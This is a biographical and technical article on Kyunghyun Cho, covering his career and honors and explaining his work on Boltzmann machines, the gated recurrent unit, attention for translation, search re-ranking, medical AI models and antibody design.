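# Kyunghyun Cho: research career and public views on AI

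## Education, posts and honors from 2009 to 2026

Kyunghyun Cho (born 1985) is a South Korean and American computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. In 2014 he co-wrote the papers that introduced the gated recurrent unit and attention for machine translation. Attention is now a core part of large language models. Cho has also criticized public warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

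As of December 2026, Cho is a professor at New York University (NYU), where he teaches computer science and data science and holds the Glen de Vries chair in health statistics. He directs NYU's Global AI Frontier Lab with Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural network research. He is also a fellow of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and chief executive of Ortet, a health AI company that launched in September 2026.

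### From Seoul to New York

Cho grew up in Seoul and took a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2009 at KAIST, a South Korean university of science and technology. He had no plans to study further. In a blog post, Cho (2021) recalls that in the fall of 2008 a friend came late to a lecture with a brochure, "possibly the ugliest" he had seen, for an English-language master's program in machine learning in Finland. Within a few months he flew to Helsinki. The program, called Macadamia, belonged to what is now Aalto University and assigned new students at random to a research group for one day a week. Cho, who did not yet know what a neural network was, was assigned to the "Bayes group," which worked on neural networks despite its name.

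He received his master's degree in April 2011 and his doctorate in April 2014. Juha Karhunen supervised both, with Tapani Raiko and Alexander Ilin as advisers. From August 2013 to January 2014, Cho visited the University of Montreal laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning (Cho, 2014). Cho returned to Montreal as a postdoctoral fellow and stayed until the summer of 2015, when he joined the NYU faculty. NYU gave him tenure in 2019. From June 2017 to May 2020 he was also a research scientist at Facebook AI Research.

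In early 2021 Cho co-founded Prescient Design, which applied machine learning to drug design. The biotechnology company Genentech bought it late that year, and he worked there as an executive director of frontier research and a senior fellow until January 2026.

Many online biographies omit that departure. In June 2026 the Simons Foundation's *Kyunghyun Cho* still listed him as an associate professor at NYU and a senior director at Genentech. Cho gives the January date on his own page, but the page still did not mention his next company in August 2026. Ortet (2026) announced its launch on September 29, with Cho as co-founder and chief executive, and confirmed that he still holds the NYU chair.

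### Conferences, a journal and a joint laboratory

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Cho has been a program chair, in charge of peer review, at the three main ones: ICLR in 2020, and ICML and NeurIPS in 2022. He has also served on the boards of ICML and ICLR. He was one of three founding editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and held the post until 2024. The journal takes submissions all year and asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims, giving less weight to how important the result seems.

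NYU and South Korea's science ministry opened the Global AI Frontier Lab as a joint project in September 2024, and Cho and LeCun have led it from the start. In November 2025, the country's justice ministry recognized Cho's contributions to AI by restoring the Korean nationality he had previously given up.

### Honors and what he did with the money

Much of Cho's recognition stems from his work on machine translation. CIFAR made him an Azrieli Global Scholar, an appointment for early-career researchers, in its program on learning in machines and brains from 2017 to 2019. On its page *Kyunghyun Cho*, CIFAR credits him and his collaborators with the attention mechanism and with a new approach to translation that industry then adopted. The page also lists Google research awards in 2016 and 2017. CIFAR lists him as an "Associate Fellow," while his own page says "Fellow."

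In November 2020 Samsung named Cho one of five winners of its first AI Researcher of the Year award. He gave the $30,000 prize to Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, to support incoming female students from Latin America, Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Korea, according to NYU Courant's *Professor Kyunghyun Cho named Samsung AI Researcher of the Year* (2020).

Cho received the Samsung Ho-Am Prize in Engineering in 2021 for his work in machine translation, according to NYU Computer Science's notice *Samsung Ho-Am Prize*. The prize is one of South Korea's best-known awards, and the engineering category honors people of Korean heritage whose work has helped industry develop for the benefit of humanity. Asia Economy (2021) reported that Cho's family accepted the prize for him at the ceremony in Seoul on June 1, and that the film director Bong Joon-ho received the arts prize the same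 day.

The prize came with 300 million won, which Cho put at about $275,000, and he gave most of it away:

- Aalto University received €30,000 for women from outside the European Union entering his old master's program, in one-time supplements of €1,000 for about five students a year. Cho remembered one woman in his own class of about twelve.
- KAIST received 100 million won for a scholarship in the name of his mother, Lim Mi-Sook. Kim, in *'The World's Top Translation Algorithm Expert' Professor*, reports that it supports female undergraduates in computing.
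- Another 100 million won set up the Baek-Gyu award for scholars of classical Korean literature and art, after the pen name of his father, a professor of Korean literature.

The gifts totaled roughly four-fifths of the prize before tax. Cho doubted that his work met the prize's criteria and took the award as recognition of what the whole field had done over decades. In his acceptance speech, he described his career as a series of accidents, beginning with the brochure, and apologized to his colleagues for being the one who received the prize. He has since argued publicly against presenting science as the work of a few great individuals.

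Cho became an associate member of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea in 2023, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Kyunghyun Cho*, which also lists best-paper awards for joint work on music classification and on breast cancer screening. He has held the chair in health statistics since February 2025, which reflects his move toward medicine. The chair is named after Glen de Vries, who co-founded the clinical trial software company Medidata.

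### Neural networks and the doctoral research

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which the program learns from examples. Training needs a score for how well the network is doing. The program uses this score to compute a gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise with a small increase in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this thousands of times. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. If the rate is too low, the network barely learns, and if it is too high, the network overshoots and can get worse.

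Cho's doctoral work dealt with restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of network on which this recipe often failed. A restricted Boltzmann machine learns a probability distribution over data. After training on handwritten digits, for example, it should give high probability to images that look like digits. It has a visible layer, with one unit per pixel, and a hidden layer, whose units come to represent features such as parts of pen strokes. Every unit is either 0 or 1, and each connects only to units in the other layer. Researchers at the time built deep networks by stacking these machines and training them one layer at a time, so the reliability of the whole stack depended on training each machine well. In his master's thesis, *Improved Learning Algorithms for Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2011), Cho describes training that starts well and then diverges, and failures that had discouraged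 people from using the machines for harder tasks.

The machine assigns an energy to every joint state of its units:

E(v, h) = −Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ

Here vᵢ is a visible unit, hⱼ a hidden unit and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. The biases bᵢ and cⱼ set how readily each unit switches on by itself. The probability of a state is exp(−E), divided by the sum of exp(−E) over all possible states, so a low energy means a high probability. The gradient that raises the probability of the training data is simple to write down:

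∇wᵢⱼ = (average of vᵢhⱼ under the data) − (average of vᵢhⱼ under the model)

A weight grows if its two units are on together more often when the training data drive the network than when the network generates its own states. The bias gradients ∇bᵢ and ∇cⱼ have the same form, with vᵢ or hⱼ alone in place of the product vᵢhⱼ.

The trouble comes from the product vᵢhⱼ, which is 0 unless both units are 1. Whether ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, or the reverse, is only a convention. If someone flips the coding of pixel i, then changing the sign of wᵢⱼ and bᵢ and adding the old wᵢⱼ to cⱼ gives a machine that assigns every image the same probability as before. Yet a gradient step on the flipped machine leads somewhere else. Cho, Raiko and Ilin (2011), in *Enhanced Gradient and Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, located the cause by rewriting the gradient:

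∇wᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ + mᵢ∇cⱼ + nⱼ∇bᵢ

Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two units under the data minus their covariance under the model. It carries the useful information, which is whether the units vary together as they should. mᵢ and nⱼ are the average activities of the visible and the hidden unit, taken halfway between data and model. The last two terms only add portions of the bias gradients to the weight gradient. If a pixel is on 95 percent of the time, mᵢ is 0.95 and almost all of ∇cⱼ is added. With the opposite coding, mᵢ is 0.05 and very little is added. When most units are on most of the time, the added terms can be much larger than Cᵢⱼ, and many hidden units drift toward the same useless feature, a copy of the visible biases.

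The "enhanced gradient" cancels the leak. Every choice of which units to flip yields its own legitimate update, and a machine with N units in all has 2ᴺ such choices. In the update for any one choice, the factor mᵢ turns into mᵢ − fᵢ, where fᵢ is 1 if pixel i is among the flipped units and 0 if not. Cho and his co-authors took a weighted average of all the updates, in which the choices that flip pixel i have a total weight of mᵢ. The average of fᵢ is then mᵢ, and the factor becomes zero. The same happens on the hidden side, and what remains is

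∇wᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ

with matching corrections to the bias gradients. A program never has to compute the 2ᴺ updates, because their average has this short form. The result is the same for either coding. It is also zero wherever the old gradient is zero, so a solution of the old rule is still a solution, and only the route to it changes. Other researchers soon took the method up; *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2013) explains it by the same weighted sum.

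Parallel tempering addressed a different problem, estimating the average under the model. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible state, so programs estimate it from samples. The standard shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from a training example and resamples the two layers in turn for a few steps, often just one. Such samples stay close to the data and can miss other regions to which the model wrongly gives high probability. Parallel tempering runs several chains of samples side by side, each with all the machine's parameters multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The chain at 0 produces pure noise and moves freely between states, while the chain at 1 samples from the actual model. The program occasionally swaps states between chains, so states found by the noisier chains can reach the chain at 1, which alone supplies samples for the gradient. Desjardins, Courville,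 Bengio and colleagues (2010) presented the method for the same machines in *Tempered Markov Chain Monte Carlo for training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* in May 2010, two months before Cho, Raiko and Ilin presented their version.

The 2011 paper tested the coding problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on a copy with every pixel flipped. Flipping leaves the information unchanged but makes most pixels 1. A machine with 36 hidden units and the ordinary gradient learned decent features from the normal digits. On the flipped digits, 18 of its hidden units were on most of the time and resembled the visible biases, and the other 18 were mostly off. With the new method, the machine learned distinct features from the flipped digits as well. Larger machines, with 361 hidden units, were tested by training a simple classifier to identify digits from the hidden units. On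 flipped digits, its accuracy was very poor after ordinary training of the machine and high after the new training.

The classification test on flipped digits changed both the gradient and the learning rate, which the new method adjusted automatically, so the accuracy figures don't show how much each change contributed. The algebra leaves little doubt that the new gradient removed the dependence on coding. On normal digits with the ordinary gradient, a constant learning rate of 0.1 did slightly better than the automatic one, whose main benefit was that users didn't have to search for a good value.

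The better evidence on the effect of tempering comes from a test on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines. Cho and colleagues trained machines of three sizes with the new rules, using each of the two sampling methods. A log-probability closer to zero means a better fit to unseen images.

| Hidden units | Log-probability, tempering | Log-probability, contrastive divergence | Accuracy, tempering | Accuracy, contrastive divergence |
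|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −127.40 | −280.91 | 71.56% | 68.48% |
| 1,000 | −129.69 | −190.80 | 72.61% | 70.39% |
| 2,000 | −131.19 | −166.72 | 71.82% | 71.39% |

Tempering made the machines far better models of the data but helped classification much less. Its lead in classification shrank from about three percentage points in the smallest machine to under half a point in the largest, so there was little reason to run the extra chains in a large machine just to get features for a classifier.

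Cho's doctoral thesis, *Foundations and Advances in Deep Learning* (2014), combines this work with later papers, ten in all. In the first part, he looks for principles that connect the many types of neural network and might explain why deep ones work so well. The papers extend the training methods to inputs with continuous values, propose a two-stage way to begin training deep Boltzmann machines, and apply deep networks to noisy images and speech recognition. Cho defended the thesis on March 21, 2014.

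By then his research had already changed direction. Near the end of his doctorate, he attended ICLR, then a new conference with what he recalled as 40 to 60 participants, and happened to sit next to Bengio at breakfast on the first day. That meeting led to his move to Montreal. The day after Cho arrived, Bengio came to his desk with four possible research topics. Cho knew nothing about one of them, machine translation, and picked it because it sounded like fun.

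## Machine translation, the gated recurrent unit and attention

When Bengio suggested machine translation in 2013, Cho had no training in it and suspected that nobody else in the laboratory did either. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), he recalls that the other topics included Boltzmann machines, his old subject, and a related kind of network that sounded "pretty much the same." Cho asked why translation, and Bengio answered that it looked like the next problem to tackle. Cho read some textbooks and old papers, but not too many, because he thought past work can impose constraints that no longer apply.

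The leading translation systems of the time were phrase-based. They stored a phrase table, a long list of phrases with possible translations and their probabilities, and combined it with other parts that engineers built and tuned separately. Cho and his colleagues wanted to replace all of this with one neural network that learned from sentences paired with their translations, an approach they came to call neural machine translation.

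### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

Sentences vary in length, but an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network solves this by reading one word at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and after each word xₜ it computes a new state from the old one:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The weights in f are the same at every step. An encoder-decoder joins two such networks. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its final state, c, summarizes the whole sentence. The decoder produces the translation word by word. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on c and the words produced so far. Training adjusts both networks together to make the human translations in the data more probable.

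Such networks were hard to train. If the first word of a sentence affects a choice 20 steps later, the training program can learn this only by computing how a small change in the first state would alter the result. This effect is a product of 20 factors, one for each step. If every factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.01, and the first word has almost no influence on how the weights change. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Cho says his early networks could in principle have learned to translate from the data, but that the team could not get them to.

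### The gated recurrent unit

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory unit (LSTM), which protects stored information with a memory cell and several gates. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler unit with only two gates, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current word and the previous state:

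r = σ(Wᵣxₜ + Uᵣhₜ₋₁)

z = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁)

The W's and U's are learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into a proposed new state, h̃. The update gate z then mixes the old state with the proposal:

h̃ = tanh(Wxₜ + U(r ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = z ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) ⊙ h̃

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each unit's value by that unit's own gate, and tanh keeps the proposal between −1 and 1. When r is near 0, the proposal depends only on the current word. When z is near 1, the unit keeps its old value.

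If a unit's update gate stays at 0.95 for 20 steps, it still holds 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of its original value, apart from anything the proposals add. With a gate of 0.5, it holds about one millionth. The same multiplication applies to the gradient along this path, so a gate near 1 also lets training link a late error to an early word. Because each unit has its own gates, some units can learn to track the last few words while others retain information from the start of the sentence. The equation differs in some later papers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, swapped z and 1 − z, so in their version a gate of 0.95 discards most of the old value.

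Cho and colleagues called the gates crucial, because plain tanh units had given them no meaningful result in preliminary experiments. They published no figures for that comparison.

### A first test inside an existing system

The team first used the network to score entries in the phrase table of Moses, a widely used open-source translation system, rather than to translate whole sentences. Moses ranks possible translations by a weighted sum of scores, and the team added to these scores the probability that the network gave to a French phrase as a translation of an English one. They trained the network for about three days on phrase pairs from the table, using only the 15,000 most frequent words in each language. Each distinct pair counted once, however common it was, because the table already recorded frequencies and the team wanted the network to learn what makes a translation plausible.

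Cho and colleagues measured the result with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation. Moses alone scored 33.30 on English-to-French news. Adding the phrase scores raised this to 33.87, and also adding a separate neural language model, which scores how likely a string of French words is, raised it to 34.64. They concluded that the two networks contributed different things. The language model added 0.77 points on top of the phrase scores, but the team did not report a run with the language model alone, so the results don't show how much the phrase scores added to the language model.

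### The limits of a single vector

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) gave the network the harder task of translating by itself, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language. Their models needed 500 megabytes of memory, while phrase-based systems often needed tens of gigabytes. But the encoder-decoder scored 13.92 BLEU, against 33.30 for Moses, a phrase-based system. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, it scored 27.03 against 35.40. Its scores fell quickly as sentences grew longer or contained more unknown words.

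One test sentence was about balancing access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network translated it into fluent French about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood collection business.

Cho and colleagues suspected that the summary vector c caused the poor results on long sentences. It had 1,000 numbers regardless of sentence length, so the network might have to drop some of a long sentence's content. But they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, which could also explain the poor results on longer ones.

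### How attention works

Bahdanau and colleagues removed the single summary of the source sentence. Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forward and the other backward. For each source word j, the two hidden states together form an annotation, hⱼ, which contains information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the words around j. The decoder can use all the annotations each time it produces a word.

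To produce word i of the translation, the program first scores each annotation against the decoder's previous state, sᵢ₋₁, using a small network with learned weights v, W and U:

eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(Wsᵢ₋₁ + Uhⱼ)

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The weighted sum of the annotations then takes the place of the fixed summary:

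cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

If the three words of a source sentence have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each annotation were a single number, say 10, 20 and 30, the weighted sum would be about 14.2, which is closest to the first word's annotation but also reflects the other two. The real annotations had 2,000 numbers each. The program computes new weights for every word of the translation.

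The network learns which words correspond without being given labelled alignments. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so gradient training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model. Attention also shortens the path between a source word and the words that depend on it, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain of states. Cho regards this as part of why attention worked.

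The weights can be plotted, and they made linguistic sense in the examples that Bahdanau and colleagues examined. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area," and the network gave the largest weight first to "Area," then to "Economic," and then to "European." For "the man," the network put weight on both words when it produced *l'*, which is useful because the right French article depends on the noun.

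Attention requires extra computation. To translate a 30-word sentence into 30 words, the model computes 900 scores, one for each pair of source and target words. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for sentences but warned that it might limit the method in other tasks.

### The English-French experiment

The team trained networks with and without attention on 348 million words of parallel text, selected from 850 million words of sources such as European Parliament and United Nations documents. Each network had a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and treated every other word as the same unknown word. The team trained each type of network once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, to separate the effect of attention from that of sentence length in training. They tested the networks on 3,003 news sentences.

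| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Among the networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored about nine points higher. More training doesn't explain the gain, because in roughly the same number of hours the network with attention went through the data 2.2 times and the one without it 4.5 times. The network with attention also had the second, backward encoder, so the gain may not be due to attention alone.

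The results by sentence length are better evidence that the single vector caused the problem. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the network without attention still scored sharply lower on long sentences, while the one with attention held steady at 50 words and beyond. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital." The network without attention ended its translation with "based on his state of health," while the one with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

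Moses still led by almost five points on the full test set. The best network beat it only on sentences without unknown words, although Moses had also trained on another 418 million words of text in one language. Neural translation had not yet reached the state of the art on ordinary text with rare words, although *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018), a history of the field, says it did so with this paper.

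A team at Google had meanwhile built nearly the same design without attention. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used several layers of LSTM units and one fixed-length vector, and scored 34.8 on the same English-French task, above the 33.3 of a phrase-based system. They reported no difficulty with long sentences, although *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) repeats the common account that their approach struggled with them. Cho recalls that Google's team used eight graphics processors while his had one. The single vector was therefore a serious problem for a small network, but a team with enough computing power could largely work around it, and attention let a university laboratory do so with less computing power.

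### What the Transformer kept and dropped

Recurrent networks with attention were still slow to train. Each state depends on the one before, so a computer can't process all the words of a sentence at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that uses attention without recurrence. The Transformer, on which today's large language models are based, trained much faster and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best.

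The Transformer kept the encoder and decoder, the softmax and the weighted sum. It changed how the scores are computed. In the Transformer's terms, the decoder state is a query q, and each annotation supplies a key k, which the program compares with the query, and a value v, which goes into the sum. The small scoring network gave way to a scaled dot product:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the length of the two vectors. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) traces dot-product scoring to a 2015 paper by Luong, Pham and Manning. The Transformer also applies attention within a sentence, so that each word draws on the words around it, and runs several sets of attention weights in parallel. It uses neither recurrence nor the GRU's gates. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, replaced the gates as the means of preventing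 vanishing gradients.

### Who deserves the credit

Cho credits the idea for attention to Dzmitry Bahdanau, a visiting intern whom Bengio had sent to work with him on translation. One morning each man came to the office with a new idea, and Bahdanau went first, sketching his on paper step by step. Cho says he could sense about halfway through that it would work, and he never mentioned his own. Bahdanau had a working version in three or four days. Cho also credits luck and Bengio's choice of problem, in keeping with his general objection to crediting single scientists.

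Bahdanau's account matches this and adds some earlier steps, in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. Bahdanau had doubted from the start that one vector could hold a sentence. He first thought of using two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, which Cho recognized as equivalent to an existing model by Alex Graves. With five weeks of his internship left, Bahdanau tried a simpler version and then had the idea of letting the decoder learn where to look. It reminded him of translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He credits Bengio with adding the word "attention" late in the writing, which may be why the paper uses it only three times and "alignment" more than 20 times.

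According to Turing Post, Karpathy complained that the Transformer paper gets about a hundred times more notice than the paper that introduced attention. Cho is sometimes credited with both. The host of the 2026 podcast said that Cho "helped develop" attention, which is reasonable because he co-authored the attention paper and had led the work on the underlying network. The host also said that Cho helped pioneer the Transformer, but he is not among that paper's eight authors.

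The encoder-decoder has a longer history. In 1997, Ñeco and Forcada (*Asynchronous translations with recurrent neural nets*) and Castaño and Casacuberta (*A connectionist approach to machine translation*) used recurrent networks to translate, the latter pair on a simple artificial task. According to the survey *Neural Network Models*, some models of that period were quite similar to later ones, but researchers did not pursue them seriously because computers were too slow.

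Cho and colleagues named Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (2013) as the closest earlier work. That system had a recurrent decoder but a different kind of encoder, and Kalchbrenner and Blunsom tested it by re-ranking another system's translations. They also noticed that their first model used the same sentence summary for every output word, although each word depends more on some parts of the source than on others. Attention corrects this flaw. Graves had used a similar weighting in 2013 to generate handwriting, as Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged, but his weights could only move forward through the text, which rules out the reordering that translation needs.

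Schmidhuber, the co-inventor of the LSTM, claims priority for a form of attention from the early 1990s. His "fast weight" systems had one network that changed the weights of another while it ran. For each input j, the first network produced two vectors, now called a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and added their outer product, the table of all products of their entries, to the second network's weights. Applying those weights to a query q gives

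Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q)

This is a weighted sum of values, with weights that depend on how well each key matches the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the method is formally equivalent to "linearised" attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler function. The equivalence doesn't cover the attention in the 2014 paper or the original Transformer, which both use a softmax, but it does show that the central operation had a close forerunner more than 20 years earlier. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, also accepts the early work as a real precedent, but credits the 2017 paper with the combination of parts that made attention work at scale.

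The ICLR conference accepted the attention paper in 2015 and named it runner-up for its 2025 Test of Time Award. The award went to Adam, a method that adjusts the learning rate for each weight during training (ICLR, 2025). The Google team's paper had received one of the two NeurIPS Test of Time awards in 2024 (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*).

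## Research in medicine and drug design, and the founding of Ortet

After joining NYU, Cho kept working on language and gradually moved toward health research. In 2019 he co-wrote papers on ranking search results and on breast-cancer screening. The ranking method used BERT, a Transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. A few years later Cho and his colleagues used the same kind of network to read hospital notes.

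### Re-ranking search results with BERT

A keyword search finds passages that share words with a question, whether or not they answer it. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) used BERT to re-rank such results. A standard keyword method, BM25, first collects 1,000 candidate passages. The program then gives BERT the question together with each passage, and BERT returns the probability that the passage is relevant. The network must run once for every passage, so the method suits a shortlist better than a whole collection.

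BERT already knew a good deal about language, so Nogueira and Cho only had to adapt it with labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. They minimized

L = −Σ log(sⱼ) − Σ log(1 − sⱼ)

where the first sum covers relevant passages and the second covers irrelevant ones. A relevant passage with s = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to L, while one with s = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

They tested the method on MS MARCO, a data set with a million questions from real users. Its standard measure, MRR@10, scores each question as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none, and then averages the scores. If the first relevant passage ranks first for one question, fourth for another and outside the top ten for a third, the average is 0.417, usually reported as 41.7. The larger BERT model scored 35.8, compared with 28.1 for the previous best system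 and 16.5 for keyword search alone. It needed less than 2 percent of the available training examples.

The project began with Rodrigo Nogueira, one of Cho's first doctoral students, who in 2016 wanted to build an AI researcher that could read the literature and answer questions. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Cho recalls that they started with a program that followed links through Wikipedia, but there were too many pages. Nogueira then turned to search. The podcast's host gave the re-ranking work a little too much credit when he said it laid the groundwork for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Nogueira and Cho themselves described retrieving, re-ranking and answering as the stages of a simple question-answering system. They greatly improved re-ranking, which many systems now use to choose what the language model reads.

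### The breast-cancer screening network

Cho's group had worked on mammograms since at least 2017. *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) described a network that did slightly worse than a committee of four radiologists at sorting exams into standard categories. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019), Wu, Phang and colleagues built a successor using 229,426 exams from 141,473 patients, with labels taken from biopsy reports.

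A mammogram is a very large image, and a tumor may fill only a small part of it. Computer memory was too limited to run a very deep network on the full image, so the team used two networks. Radiologists outlined the biopsied spots, and a deep network learned from these outlines to classify squares of 256 by 256 pixels. The program moved this network across each image to produce one heatmap of likely malignant spots and another of likely benign spots. A shallower network then took the exam's four full images and their heatmaps and estimated the chance of cancer in each breast.

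The team measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen breast with cancer than to a randomly chosen breast without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On exams typical of routine screening, the network's AUC was 0.895 with the heatmaps and 0.840 without them.

Fourteen readers, 12 of them attending radiologists, then judged 720 exams that the network also scored. The exams covered 1,440 breasts, 62 of which had cancer.

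| | AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.876 | 0.318 |
| Average reader | 0.778 | 0.364 |
| Reader and network averaged | 0.891 | 0.431 |

The network had a higher AUC than any single reader, but it fell below the average reader on precision-recall, which depends on how many of the flagged breasts really have cancer. The two measures can give different rankings because cancer is rare. A reader who wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,378 breasts without cancer raises 69 false alarms. These outnumber the cancers but lower the AUC only a little. Combining the network with the readers gave the best results on both measures, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

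Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the test set was small and that reading screening images is only the first step in a diagnosis. Radiologists call patients back for more images before deciding on a biopsy. The team released its code and weights for others to test. Research has since moved to systems that combine ordinary and 3D mammograms, and *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a prospective clinical study of one, which tests it on new patients rather than old records.

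### NYUTron and hospital notes

Most tools that predict what will happen to hospital patients need data in fixed fields, such as heart rate or age. Few of these tools reach hospitals because preparing the data takes so much work. But doctors already write the important facts in their notes, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues, including Cho, trained a network called NYUTron to read those notes (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023).

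NYUTron is a BERT-style network with 109 million parameters. The team first trained it to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from four NYU Langone Health hospitals. They then fine-tuned it separately for five prediction tasks and tested it on notes from after the training period.

| Prediction | AUC | Gain over a conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 79.9% | 5.36% |
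| Death in hospital | 94.9% | 7.43% |
| Length of stay | 78.7% | 12.3% |
| Initial denial of the insurance claim | 87.2% | 14.7% |
| Burden of chronic illness | 89.4% | not compared |

Six physicians also predicted readmission for 20 patients, 11 of whom had been readmitted. NYUTron identified nine of the 11 and the median physician about half, with the same rate of false alarms, but 20 cases are too few to establish which was better.

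A much larger live test ran from January to April 2022. NYUTron read the notes for 29,286 discharges as doctors signed them, and it predicted 2,692 of the 3,271 readmissions. Only about one in five of its warnings was correct, so it flagged some 13,000 discharges, or 45 percent of the total. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had predicted and judged 27 preventable. The trial did not change patients' care, so it measured accuracy but not benefit to patients. Jiang and colleagues called for randomized trials to measure the benefit.

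NYUTron's accuracy also varied between departments, patient groups and months. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by comparing readmission predictions across four hospitals and across patients grouped by insurance, race, age and illness. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Cho again co-authored, introduced Lang1, a family of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

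### Lab-in-the-loop antibody design

While this hospital work continued, Cho was designing drugs at Prescient Design and then at Genentech. Many modern drugs are antibodies, proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. Researchers often start with an antibody that binds weakly and look for changes that improve it. Each position in the protein can hold any of 20 amino acids, so changing five out of 60 positions allows more than 13 trillion variants, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them.

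Prescient Design's answer was lab-in-the-loop, which works in rounds:

1. **Generate.** Generative models propose variants of a starting antibody.
2. **Rank.** Other models predict several properties of each variant, including how tightly it will bind. A selection program then picks a batch, weighing how good each variant looks against how much a test of it would teach the models.
3. **Test.** The laboratory makes the chosen antibodies and measures them.
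4. **Retrain.** The measurements, including the failures, go back into the models before the next round.

The team published its results in 2025, after designing and testing more than 1,800 variants against four targets. The targets were EGFR and HER2, receptors that drive the growth of some cancers, and IL-6 and OSM, signals involved in inflammation. For every target, the team found variants that bound 3 to 100 times more tightly than the antibody it had started from. The best had a dissociation constant of around 100 picomolar.

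The dissociation constant K is the concentration of antibody at which half of the target molecules have an antibody attached, so a lower value means tighter binding. At a concentration C of free antibody, the share of occupied targets is

C / (C + K)

At C = 1 nanomolar, an antibody with K = 10 nanomolar occupies about 9 percent of its targets. A hundredfold improvement lowers K to 0.1 nanomolar, or 100 picomolar, and raises the share to 91 percent.

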